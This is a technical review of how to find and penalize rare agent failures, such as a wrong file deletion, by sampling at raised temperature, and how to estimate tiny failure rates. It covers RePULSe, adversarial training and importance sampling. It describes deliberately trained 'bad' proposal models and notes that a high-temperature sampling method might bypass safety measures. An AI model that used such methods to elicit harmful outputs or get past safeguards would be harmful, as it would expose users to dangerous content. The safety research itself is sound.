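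This route to safety doesn't require C's logit to fall in any context. The agent makes the copy early, before many stray tokens have built up, and copying may already be fairly common. The penalty can therefore act on behavior the deployed agent also shows, rather than on a rare command in a strange context.

Whether training at raised temperature makes early actions more cautious depends on the update rule. Under the matched and uncorrected rules, the credit an early action gets depends on what happened later in the raised-temperature rollout, as in SARSA. Applying a single weight to the whole rollout removes the effect of later noise on average, so it encourages no more caution than ordinary training. Weighting each token separately corrects only for that token's probability, so the reward still reflects the noisy steps that followed and some of the incentive for caution remains.

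Unlike the cliff walker, which can't reduce its share of random moves, a language model under the matched rule can cancel most of the noise by enlarging its logits. The reason for copying then disappears. Where junk tokens are common, training may also favor short commands, and few of them, whether or not they are safer. At temperature 1.5 in the example with junk, a five-token command has a 51 percent chance of containing no junk tokens, compared with 0.13 percent for a 50-token one.

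### Entropy, penalties and a fixed cliff

The most direct evidence for learned caution comes from Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, who cite the cliff-walking comparison as a precedent. They study agents that earn a bonus for randomness and pay a penalty for failure. Such an agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid x_t)) - p\,c_t\right)\right]$$

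where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the agent's choice there, $c_t$ is a cost that signals failure and $p$ is the size of the penalty. The authors call $\alpha$ the temperature. It is a weight in the training objective and not a sampling setting, but the best policy is a softmax of action values divided by $\alpha$, so it adds randomness in a similar way.

Their main theorem concerns states from which the agent can still avoid failure forever. For any positive $\alpha$, a large enough finite penalty makes every action that would make failure unavoidable arbitrarily unlikely. The rest of the policy then comes arbitrarily close to the best policy for a world in which those actions are forbidden. No finite penalty makes these actions impossible, because softmax gives every action some probability. But above a certain penalty, an agent that always takes its most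 likely action never fails. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, predictable dynamics and a perfectly optimized policy.

A grid with a cliff in the middle of its bottom row shows how the caution arises. In one version, a fence blocks any step into the cliff, so an agent next to it has three moves instead of four. Its maximum entropy there is ln 3, or 1.10, instead of ln 4, or 1.39, so it earns a smaller entropy bonus near the cliff. As $\alpha$ rises, the agent takes longer routes farther from the cliff. If $\alpha$ is too high, it may never reach the goal.

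In the version without a fence, only the penalty keeps the agent out. Massiani and colleagues found that a high enough $\alpha$ eventually overcomes any fixed penalty. The softmax explains much of this. If a dangerous action is worth 14 less than a safe one, its odds are $e^{-14}$, or one in 1.2 million, when $\alpha$ is 1. When $\alpha$ is 2, they rise to $e^{-7}$, or one in 1,100, and the gap would have to grow to 28 to bring them back to one in 1.2 million. The penalty therefore has to grow with $\alpha$. The same applies to training a language model with an entropy bonus, but raising only the sampling temperature does not reward randomness.

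Massiani and colleagues also trained neural networks to control two simulated machines. One task was to balance a pendulum that starts upright. The reward encouraged the agent to lean the pendulum toward 40 degrees, an angle the motor was too weak to hold. Reaching 90 degrees counted as a failure. They trained the policies without outside disturbances, then tested them by taking each policy's most likely action and adding random disturbances to it. Motor commands ranged from −2 to 2. The table gives the share of test episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs.

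| $\alpha$ in training | No disturbance | Up to ±1.0 | Up to ±1.6 | Up to ±2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |

Agents trained with a higher $\alpha$ kept the pendulum closer to upright, even after the researchers removed the randomness from their choices. The second machine, a one-legged hopping robot, showed the same trend, but with noisier results. With disturbances at half the range of its controls, its success rate was 31 percent at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 92 percent at $\alpha = 0.8$. The cautious robots hopped more slowly, and in some runs at high $\alpha$ they learned to stand still.

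The experiments support the idea that caution learned under noise can persist after the noise is removed, but the benefit appeared only when the researchers added disturbances, because every pendulum agent was already safe without them. A language model trained at temperature 2 and deployed at temperature 1 has less noise in deployment, but the remaining noise causes rare wrong deletions. Caution could reduce the harm from these deletions, but it could also slow the agent down or lead it to do very little.

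All of these agents moved through grids or controlled simulated machines. No published experiment appears to test whether a language-model agent trained at raised temperature learns the same kind of caution and keeps it at deployment. Massiani and colleagues advise against lowering $\alpha$ during training, a common practice, when robustness matters. A trainer who gradually lowered the rollout temperature from 2 to 1 might likewise find that the agent stopped making copies.

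### Keeping the junk out

The simplest way to avoid garbled rollouts is to truncate the vocabulary. The rule that worked best for Roush and colleagues, top-nσ, keeps only tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest logit. Raising the temperature shrinks the standard deviation and each logit's distance from the highest by the same factor, so the set of allowed tokens is the same at every temperature. With n set to 1, the Qwen3.5-9B agent resolved 51 of 100 issues at temperature 2, compared with 36 at temperature 1.

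Top-nσ keeps the agent working by removing the kind of token needed to find rare failures. It typically kept one or two tokens, and in the A/B/C example with junk it would keep only A. Roush and colleagues also tried forcing it to keep at least two candidates for every token. The share of issues resolved fell to 42 percent at temperature 1.5 and 22 percent at temperature 2, and malformed actions rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per episode at temperature 2. Much of a command has only one correct spelling, so allowing even one alternative for every token causes errors.

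A looser cutoff might keep C and still exclude junk. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removes tokens that are less than $e^{-13}$ times as likely as the top token, and reports stable reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The pruning is meant to address a different problem from garbled text. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities, and the resulting errors can be largest for unlikely tokens.

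At temperature 1, this cutoff excludes C, whose probability is $e^{-14}$ times A's. At 1.5, C's probability is $e^{-9.3}$ times A's and each junk token's is $e^{-13.3}$ times A's, so the cutoff keeps C and removes the junk. At temperature 2, it keeps both. The method works in this example only because C is much more likely than the junk and the temperature is right. In a real vocabulary, some dangerous tokens may be no more likely than nonsense, and no cutoff based on probability alone could separate the two.

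### Heating one decision

A trainer can instead raise the temperature for a single token and run the rest of the task at the deployment temperature. In the example with junk, raising only the decision to temperature 2 produces a wrong deletion after 50 clean tokens in about one of every 6,400 attempts. That is about 200 times as often as in an ordinary run and 1,800 times as often as when the whole run is at 1.5. Heating only one token also keeps the importance weights manageable, because each rollout's weight is one ratio instead of a long product. In the example without junk, a million rollouts with one heated decision would estimate the agent's average reward about as well as 890,000 ordinary rollouts, compared with about nine ordinary rollouts when 100 decisions are heated.

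*Flaming-hot Initiation with Regular Execution Sampling for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this on mathematics and programming problems. The method samples the first token of each answer at a very high temperature from a limited set of candidates, then samples the rest normally. Adding it to PPO training improved single-answer accuracy in all five comparisons, by 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points. For example, Qwen2's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.2 to 82.0 percent.

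Chen and colleagues avoided raising the temperature for later tokens in training because a token sampled that way after "1+2=" would often be wrong. Such mistakes are useful in a search for failures. In a separate test without training, they also raised the temperature for a single token at different points in an answer. The share of problems solved within ten attempts rose by 3.6 percentage points when that token was at the start of the answer, 0.6 points at the start of the second line, and 1.2 points at the start of the third. It rose by 2.5 points when the token was at the place where a second model judged that the answer first went wrong. This suggests that the choice of token matters a good deal.

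Chen and colleagues briefly warn that their sampling method might bypass a model's safety measures, and argue that training with the method would reduce this danger. Such training is close to penalizing failures found at raised temperature, but they tested it only on mathematics and code, not on agents or harmful outputs.

*STARK* (2025) describes a team of agents in which the planner runs at a high temperature and the coding agent runs at a low one, to combine varied plans with reliable code. A trainer could also use this division to explore unusual plans without garbling the commands.

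The trainer still has to know at which decision to raise the temperature. If the wrong deletion could occur at any of 100 tokens and the trainer raises the temperature at one chosen at random, failures in clean contexts become only two or three times as common as in ordinary runs. Raising the temperature only at tokens that name a file or begin a destructive command would be far more efficient, but would miss dangers nobody had thought of.

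Raising the temperature for only one decision also removes most of the learned caution, because the agent no longer has to plan for many noisy steps. In the earlier example with 50 decisions beside irreplaceable files, raising one decision to temperature 2 leaves an average loss of only about 0.08 points, so making a copy is no longer worth the 1-point deduction. The penalty for a wrong deletion would have to rise from 100 to about 1,300 points before copying became worthwhile again.

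## Experiments that train on deliberately sampled failures

No published experiment appears to have penalized an agent for failures found at a raised temperature and then measured its failure rate at the deployment temperature. The closest studies either train agents on failures that ordinary sampling finds or search for rare failures in short texts written without tools.

*SENTINEL* (2026) describes a training loop for tool-using agents. One component looks for recurring errors in the agent's failed rollouts, another writes new tasks that target those errors, and the agent then practices the tasks with reinforcement learning. The loop can use only errors that occur in the rollouts, and a one-in-a-million deletion would almost never occur there.

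Reinforcement learning also makes some bad actions common by rewarding them. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that if only success earns a reward, a long-shot attempt always has a higher expected reward than a safe fallback. Their method trains a model to use the fallback when it is unlikely to succeed. They found that simply giving the fallback an intermediate reward was brittle. The confirmation request in the A/B/C example is such a fallback, but the wrong deletion there is a rare sampling accident rather than a gamble that training encouraged.

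Temperature alone may matter little when failures are already common. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model, given the same prompts many times, responded unsafely about 5.5 percent of the time at temperature 0, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1. Most of these failures therefore didn't depend on random sampling, and searching at a higher temperature would have added few new ones.

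### How RePULSe searches for bad outputs

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao et al., NeurIPS 2025) reports the closest experiment on rare outputs. Its method, RePULSe (Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences), trains two language models side by side. One is the policy, and the other is a proposal, which can start as a copy of the policy and learns to write outputs that earn low rewards.

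The proposal tries to match a target distribution, which takes the policy's own probabilities and tilts them toward low rewards:

$$\sigma(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{-\rho\,r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{-\rho\,r(y')}}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the policy's probability for output $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose C, the wrong deletion, earns −1, the other two actions earn 0, and $\rho$ is 14. The tilt then adds 14 to C's logit and doesn't change the others. The target gives A and C 49 percent each and B 2 percent.

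Nobody can sample from this target directly, because the sum runs over every possible output. Each training step approximates it as follows:

1. The proposal writes several outputs for each prompt.
2. The algorithm weights each output in proportion to $p(y)e^{-\rho r(y)}/q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the proposal's probability for it, and rescales the weights for each prompt so that they add up to one.
3. The proposal's parameters move toward the target, using these weighted outputs as evidence of what the target contains.
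4. The policy writes its own outputs, which supply an ordinary REINFORCE update.
5. The policy's parameters move in a direction that combines the ordinary update with a second term that makes the weighted bad outputs less likely:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log p(y)\right] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\left[\nabla\log p(y)\right]$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. With exact samples from the target, $\alpha = 1$ and a step size of 1, that term lowers C's logit by 0.49, raises A's by 0.46 and raises B's by 0.02. The single penalty on C described earlier produced the same changes at about twice the size, so RePULSe squeezes B in the same way. Zhao and colleagues usually got the best results with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.1, the push on C would still be about 60,000 times as strong as the average push in ordinary training.

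Training pushes C down less strongly as C becomes rarer. Once training has made C 100 times less likely, C's share of the target drops from 49 percent to 0.9 percent. The trainer would have to increase $\rho$ to keep reducing C at the same pace.

Because the target includes the policy's current probabilities, the weights favor bad outputs that the policy is more likely to produce. In limited tests, a target based only on the original model's probabilities worked less well. Reward still counts for much more than likelihood at the values of $\rho$ that generally worked best, which were between 5 and 30. Even at 5, an output that scores one point lower than another can be about 150 times less likely and still get the same weight.

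The proposal needs to find many kinds of failure, so Zhao and colleagues train it with a KL divergence that penalizes it for missing parts of the target. They adapted the training method from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao et al., 2024), which reports that this kind of sampler can draw undesirable outputs from a pretrained model. With a simpler method, if all the samples for a prompt happened to be identical, the update made that output even more likely, and the proposal could get stuck producing it.

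Zhao and colleagues also tried updating the policy on low-reward outputs using each output's actual reward minus their average. The policy soon learned to produce bad outputs, because the update reinforced any that scored above that average. The same could happen to anyone who trains mostly on failures, for example by sampling a group of rollouts at temperature 2, where nearly all of them fail, and subtracting the group's average reward.

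### An exact test with two tokens

The first experiment used a task so small that Zhao and colleagues could compute the failure rate exactly. DistilGPT2, a small early language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. The researchers calculated the total probability of a bad output by adding up the probabilities of the listed tokens in first position, and then in second position after each of about 50,000 possible first tokens.

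PPO and REINFORCE reduced this probability quickly at first but made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and ended at a much lower level. All the methods had nearly the same average reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning stalled partly because each batch contained just 500 samples. If one output in 10,000 is bad, only about 5 percent of such batches contain a bad output to penalize.

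The improvement may have had drawbacks that the similar average rewards don't reflect. By the end of training, the policy typically completed the prompt with one neutral word written twice, as in "member member", which the classifier rated highly. A strong KL penalty made the outputs much more varied, and RePULSe still produced fewer bad outputs than versions of REINFORCE with extra penalties for low rewards, at a similar average return (the reward minus the KL penalty).

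Late in training, the proposal's typical outputs began with the policy's usual first word and followed it with a vulgar one, so the penalties applied in a context that the policy itself often reached. Sampling both words at a high temperature, by contrast, would often have changed the first word as well.

### Larger models and held-out prompts

Zhao and colleagues then trained two small chat models on 20,000 prompts, a mix of ordinary requests and adversarial prompts meant to elicit harmful answers.

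| | Smaller setting | Larger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of reward scores | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Score that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Held-out test prompts | 10,000, with 5 outputs each | 2,500, with 4 outputs each |
| Training runs per result | 10 | 5 |

They read outputs and set each cutoff at a score below which most were egregiously bad. These cutoffs left out some bad outputs but avoided counting many that were merely irrelevant or nonsensical.

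The alternatives were PPO, REINFORCE, and a version of REINFORCE that made penalties grow exponentially as the score fell. A fourth kept RePULSe's second loss but drew the bad outputs from the policy instead of a separate proposal. RePULSe needs two sets of samples at each step, so it went through the prompts twice while the alternatives went through them four times. Every method included a KL penalty.

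Zhao and colleagues compared the share of bad outputs with the average return across a range of settings for each method. RePULSe offered the best trade-off where bad outputs were rarest in the smaller experiment, and it also improved the trade-off in the larger one. The comparison with the fourth method is the most useful for judging raised temperature because both methods applied the same extra penalty, so RePULSe's advantage suggests that a separate source of failures helped. RePULSe also appeared to make both models more robust to adversarial attacks.

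The paper shows the rates of bad outputs only in graphs, but another measure suggests roughly how high they were. Zhao and colleagues also compared the average return on the worst outputs, and they chose the share of outputs to include so that the scores resembled those below the cutoff. That share was 0.01 percent in the smaller setting and 0.3 percent in the larger one. These failures were rare enough to miss easily in casual use, but much more common than one in a million.

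Ordinary training could still find some of these failures. In the smaller setting, REINFORCE drew 400,000 samples over four passes through the prompts, which would include about 40 bad outputs at a rate of 0.01 percent. A one-in-a-million failure would appear less than once on average in the same run. RePULSe's success on the larger models therefore shows that training on extra failures can help when ordinary sampling finds a few, but it doesn't show what happens when ordinary sampling finds none. The two-token test comes closer to that case, but its task is much simpler.

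The results also depended on how long training lasted. With weaker KL penalties, the policies kept improving for longer. After two passes through the prompts, RePULSe could still beat alternatives trained for two passes, but it fell far behind those trained for four. Zhao and colleagues expect it to pull ahead again with enough computation, but they did not test this.

### What carries over to raised temperature

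RePULSe penalizes outputs sampled from a proposal distribution, but Zhao and colleagues measure success by sampling from the trained policy. The improvement therefore carried over from the distribution used to find failures to the policy's ordinary outputs. A trainer who penalizes failures found at temperature 2 would need the same carryover to the deployment temperature.

Experiments in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal et al., 2025) add support for the earlier caution about off-policy penalties. On bandits and reasoning tasks, off-policy updates worked better when they relied more on positive rewards than on negative ones. RePULSe's success is compatible with this result because only its extra penalties use samples from the proposal, while the policy still learns from rewards for its own outputs.

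Tilting by reward also finds failures much more selectively than raising the temperature does. In the A/B/C example, a tilt with $\rho$ at about 6.9 makes the wrong deletion as common as it is at temperature 2. The confirmation request stays at 4.7 percent under the tilt but rises to 18 percent at temperature 2. The tilt avoids the drift in unrelated choices that uncorrected penalties cause at temperature 2, because a choice with no effect on the reward keeps its ordinary probability.

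The selectivity depends on the reward, however. Suppose we add the 100,000 junk tokens from the previous section and give them the same reward as the wrong deletion. Junk would outnumber wrong deletions by about 250 to 1 in the target, no matter how strong the tilt is. If the wrong deletion scored one point lower than junk and $\rho$ were 10, there would be about 89 wrong deletions for each junk token. A developer could thus use the reward to separate dangerous actions from equally unlikely nonsense, which temperature can't do.

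The experiments show both good and poor targeting. When asked how to steal a friend's car, the SmolLM policy complimented the question and then avoided answering. The proposal began in nearly the same way but went on to discuss methods. A trainer would want this kind of failure because it branches off from text the policy normally writes. On harmless prompts, though, the proposal tended to produce nonsense, because nonsense also earned low scores.

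Searching for failures would be harder with an agent. RePULSe's outputs were at most 100 tokens long, and none of them changed files or determined what the model would see next. Harm was also measured only by a reward model's graded score, which helps the proposal learn because a slightly bad output can lead it toward a worse one. A penalty that applies only after a wrong deletion provides no such guidance. Zhao and colleagues expect learning to become harder when the original model rarely produces bad outputs, because the proposal then has little to learn from.

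Raised temperature could help with that last problem by supplying the first few failures for a proposal to learn from, but this combination is untested. Unlike sampling the policy at a higher temperature alone, it would also require building a deliberately bad model. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable proposal could do serious harm if someone leaked or stole it.

Zhao and colleagues did not try sampling failures at a raised temperature, but adding this to their two-token test would take little work. They have released their code, and each training run took at most 30 minutes on one GPU. A researcher could replace the proposal with the policy at temperature 1.5 or 2 and compute the exact probability of a bad output at temperature 1. That would test how well the penalties transfer between temperatures, though two tokens are too few to show much of the drift that affects a long agent task.

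### A bandit with catastrophes

The idea of training on dangerous cases more often than they occur in use is older than RePULSe. One analysis treats it as a bandit problem, in which a learner tries several options to find out which gives the highest reward. Catastrophes do no harm while the learner explores, because the cases are simulated or human overseers only evaluate the choices. The learner then commits to one option for real use. An option can earn a reward of up to $b$ on each case, and it loses $1/\tau$ for a catastrophe, where $\tau$ is a small tolerance for risk.

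With a standard algorithm and ordinary cases, the number of samples needed grows with $(b+1/\tau)^2$. If $\tau$ is one in a million, this factor is about a trillion. A simpler procedure that tries each option until a catastrophe should have appeared still takes on the order of a million trials per option.

The learner can do much better if it has a rough idea of where each option fails. It samples those cases deliberately, reweights each penalty to reflect how often the case occurs in use, and caps the result. Suppose that, for every dangerous case, the learner's sampling probability is at least $1/a$ of that case's true share of catastrophes. The number of samples then grows with

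$$\left(b + a(\varepsilon + b)\right)^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in payoff that the learner will accept. The risk tolerance $\tau$ has dropped out, so rarer catastrophes no longer require more samples. The proof shows that an option within $\varepsilon$ of the best under the capped penalties is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best in real use, provided at least one option never causes a catastrophe.

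If we treat each sampled run as a case, we can use $a$ to judge a way of sampling an agent. When the only failure is the wrong deletion after 50 clean tokens, $a$ is the average number of attempts needed to produce it once. From the figures in the previous section, $a$ is about 1.3 million under ordinary sampling, 11.5 million with the whole run at temperature 1.5, and 6,400 with only the decision at temperature 2. An ideal proposal that produced the failure in half its attempts would reduce $a$ to 2.

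The theory therefore supports searching for failures, but it supports raising the temperature only when that makes the deployed agent's own failures more frequent. Its conditions are also demanding, because the learner must know how often each case occurs in use, and its guesses must cover every way any option can fail. The learner also chooses among fixed options, whereas penalizing one failure in a neural network can change the network's behavior in other cases.

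### Adversarial training and ordinary failures

Training on failures can make them harder to find without measurably reducing the ordinary failure rate. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). They used a language model to continue short stories and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which a character was injured. They counted a failure when the classifier let an injury through.

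Human contractors looked for such failures by writing and editing stories until the classifier accepted a description of an injury. In another round, a language model paraphrased their earlier successes. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted important words and suggested replacements. Ziegler and colleagues added the examples from each round to the training data and removed an equal number of ordinary ones.

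| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in ordinary story continuations | 2 | 2 |

In the ordinary test of 100,033 snippets, which were not adversarially selected, one intermediate classifier missed three injuries and the other missed two. Adversarial training roughly doubled the effort needed to find a failure but had no detectable effect on how often failures occurred without an adversarial search.

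Counts this small could hide a severalfold change in either direction. Training also had few failures left to fix, because Ziegler and colleagues had set the classifiers to be very strict. Each one blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, which barely affected story quality because the system could keep generating until a continuation passed. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that training on the discovered failures had no effect on ordinary ones.

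The experiment is also an imperfect comparison with raised temperature, because the contractors searched for unusual inputs to a classifier. Nobody penalized the model that wrote the stories, so the experiment can't show whether a penalty would shift probability among that model's outputs. It does illustrate the earlier warning against judging success by how rarely the search itself finds failures.

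RePULSe reduced the rate of bad outputs in ordinary sampling, and two differences might explain the contrast. Its proposal kept following the policy's current outputs, whereas the contractors could write stories that the generator would seldom produce. The chat models also had more failures left to remove in ordinary sampling, since even a rate of 0.01 percent is about five times the rate of two misses in 100,033 snippets. Neither paper varied these factors, so both explanations are conjecture.

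## Measuring rare failures at the deployment temperature

Even with 100,033 ordinary snippets, Ziegler and colleagues could not tell whether adversarial training had changed a failure rate of about one in 50,000. The wrong deletion in the A/B/C example is about 25 times rarer. Testing the trained agent at temperature 2 would take far fewer samples, because the deletion is 940 times as common there, but the result could be badly misleading. If only 1 percent of the penalties' effect on C's logit carries over from garbled text to clean contexts, the rate can fall by 90 percent at temperature 2 but by less than 5 percent at temperature 1.

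### The cost of counting

If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in $N$ runs is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the usual 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

A million clean runs therefore only support the claim that the rate is below three in a million. Showing that it is below one in ten million takes about 30 million clean runs. At a minute per run, that would take one machine 57 years. If the test produces a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, so the tester needs 47 million runs to show the same thing.

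Measuring an improvement can take even more decisions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that training has halved C's rate from 7.9 × 10⁻⁷, a tester needs roughly 60 million decisions each from the original agent and the trained one. Detecting a tenfold cut takes about 13 million from each.

A tester who knows the dangerous command in advance can record C's probability at every decision in ordinary rollouts, without waiting for the agent to sample it. The average of these probabilities is an unbiased estimate of how often the agent would choose C. A few decisions would be enough if every context resembled the A/B/C example. If C instead has an 8 percent chance in one context out of 100,000 and almost no chance elsewhere, the overall rate is about the same, but a sample of 1,000 contexts has a 99 percent chance of missing that context. The method also covers only the commands that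 the tester thought to list.

### Reweighting failures from a proposal

Importance sampling is a more general solution. The tester draws outputs from a proposal that fails more often than the deployed agent, then multiplies each failure by its importance weight:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,F(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q$$

Here $p$ is the agent's distribution at its deployment temperature, $q$ is the proposal, and $F(y)$ is 1 if output $y$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. As under the weighted rule, $q$ cancels in the average, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is the true failure rate $\mu$. This holds only if the proposal gives nonzero probability to every failure the deployed agent could produce.

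For a single decision, the same model at temperature 2 is a good proposal distribution. In the A/B/C example, 100,000 samples from it give an estimate with a standard error of about 12 percent, as precise as one from 94 million decisions sampled at the deployment temperature. Raising the temperature can therefore help measure a failure even if penalizing the failures found there does not reduce it. This advantage disappears over long rollouts at raised temperature, because the importance weights multiply across decisions.

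Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that the best proposal is the deployed model's own distribution restricted to its failures. Every sample would then be a failure with weight $\mu$, so one sample would give $\mu$ exactly. Sampling from this distribution directly is generally infeasible, so practical methods approximate it. Zhao and colleagues considered a target of the same form for RePULSe, restricted to outputs whose reward falls below a threshold.

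A poor approximation can be worse than no estimate. Suppose the agent can delete the wrong directory in two ways. It mistypes a name with probability one in ten million and follows an outdated link with probability nine in ten million, so the total is one in a million. When sampled from a poor proposal, the agent mistypes the name half the time but follows the outdated link only once in a million samples. In 10,000 samples, there is a 99 percent chance that the link never comes up. If it doesn't, the estimate is about one in ten million, a tenth of the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 1 percent.

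In the remaining 1 percent of cases, the link usually comes up once, with a weight of 0.9, and the estimate is about 90 times the true rate. The estimator is still unbiased, because these rare overestimates balance the common underestimates. But a developer who runs it once will probably get a precise-looking number that is a tenth of the true rate. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage.

Angell and colleagues mix some of the original model's distribution into the proposal, which prevents infinite weights. This mixing would not help much in this example, because the original model follows the outdated link as rarely as the proposal does.

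Penalty training makes under-coverage more dangerous. If the trainer finds failures with this proposal, the penalties might eliminate the mistyped names and leave the outdated link untouched. A tester who reuses the proposal would see the estimated rate drop almost to zero, while the true rate falls by only 10 percent. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggests making rare events rarer by training a model to lower the estimate itself, which raises the same concern. ARC notes that with importance sampling this is essentially adversarial training. The final test should therefore use a proposal built for the trained agent and independent of the search that found the penalized failures.

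### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on 313 harmful requests and five open-weight chat models, sampled at temperature 1. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests under greedy decoding, but to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 samples. For each model, the researchers built a proposal distribution by adjusting the model's internal activations so that it refused less often. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the adjustment.

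The estimates from 1,000 proposal samples generally tracked those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The paper reports needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, with about 500 being enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that probability, 10,000 ordinary samples contain only about one failure, so the comparison is weak evidence about rarer events. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no failure. Some of their estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request, were far too small to check by direct counting.

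Rewording that request raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³. Across 309 requests with 25 rewordings each, innocent changes of wording often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. A tester of the deletion agent would likewise need to try many instructions and directory layouts, because a penalty could work well for one wording and poorly for another. However, estimates for 30 percent of the rewordings predicted the worst-case risk among the rest fairly well.

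Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events, constructing more than 300 whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 10⁻⁹, in GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. They sample from a proposal, which is a copy of the model with slightly changed weights. Training makes the event more likely under the proposal while keeping it close enough to the original model that a few samples don't dominate the estimate. For events that depend on whether certain tokens appear, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for the proposal's training.

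Efficient estimates can still be imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the average 95th-percentile error for events with probability below 10⁻⁷ was 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a hundred million from one in a hundred thousand, but confirming that a penalty has made a failure ten times rarer would take more samples or repeated estimates.

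Weighted-ensemble sampling does not require building a proposal. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts it from molecular simulation. The original model generates many outputs in parallel, and at checkpoints the method shifts computation toward those that look more likely to lead to failure. For example, suppose there are 100 rollouts, each representing 1 percent of the probability, and one begins listing directories outside the build folder. The method could replace it with 50 copies, each representing 0.02 percent, and replace the other 99 with 50 drawn from among them, each representing 1.98 percent. All 100 then continue independently. The estimated failure rate is the total probability represented by the rollouts that end in failure.

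Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the partial outputs, but poor grouping makes it noisier. They tested it on toxic stories from a 33-million-parameter model, using a prompt for which ordinary sampling gave a reference rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The best versions grouped early text by the model's internal representations and later text by a toxicity score. With 14,336 samples, their averages over 40 repetitions came within 5 percent of the reference rate, but the standard deviation of a single estimate was larger than the rate. These versions were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, whereas grouping by the toxicity score throughout was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

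The same study shows how a proposal can miss failures in practice. On another prompt, two proposal-based methods, including the one from Angell and colleagues, came within 8 percent of the reference. Liu and colleagues then widened the definition of a toxic story and recalculated the rates from the same samples. The proposal-based estimates were about 60 percent too low, while the weighted-ensemble estimates stayed within 15 percent. A developer who later learns of a new kind of dangerous deletion would face the same problem, because the old proposal was not designed to find it.

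These experiments used text without tools. Applying the weighted ensemble to an agent would mean copying its text, files and any running programs at every checkpoint. That is feasible in a disposable test environment but difficult when the agent interacts with outside services.

### Choosing an estimator

The right way to score an estimator depends on which errors matter more. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods on small transformers that always output their likeliest token, so a rare output could only come from an unusual input. Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling. ARC points out that importance sampling returns zero when it finds no failing input, whereas activation extrapolation can still give a nonzero estimate.

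Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same setting and examined the scoring rule. If $r$ is the true probability divided by the estimate, one version of the rule that Wu and Hilton used charges a loss of

$$r - \ln r - 1$$

Under this rule, an estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu modified the rule to keep the loss at zero finite and let the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates. The choice affected which method won. Their method, which searches activations in stages, beat the strongest baseline on two of three models when both kinds of error were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the baseline could win because it tended to overestimate.

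A developer deciding whether to release an agent may reasonably accept some overestimation of the failure rate for the sake of safety. Overestimation is more of a problem when comparing rates before and after training, because the bias cancels only if training leaves it unchanged. Penalties could easily change the bias by removing the failures that the estimator is best at detecting.

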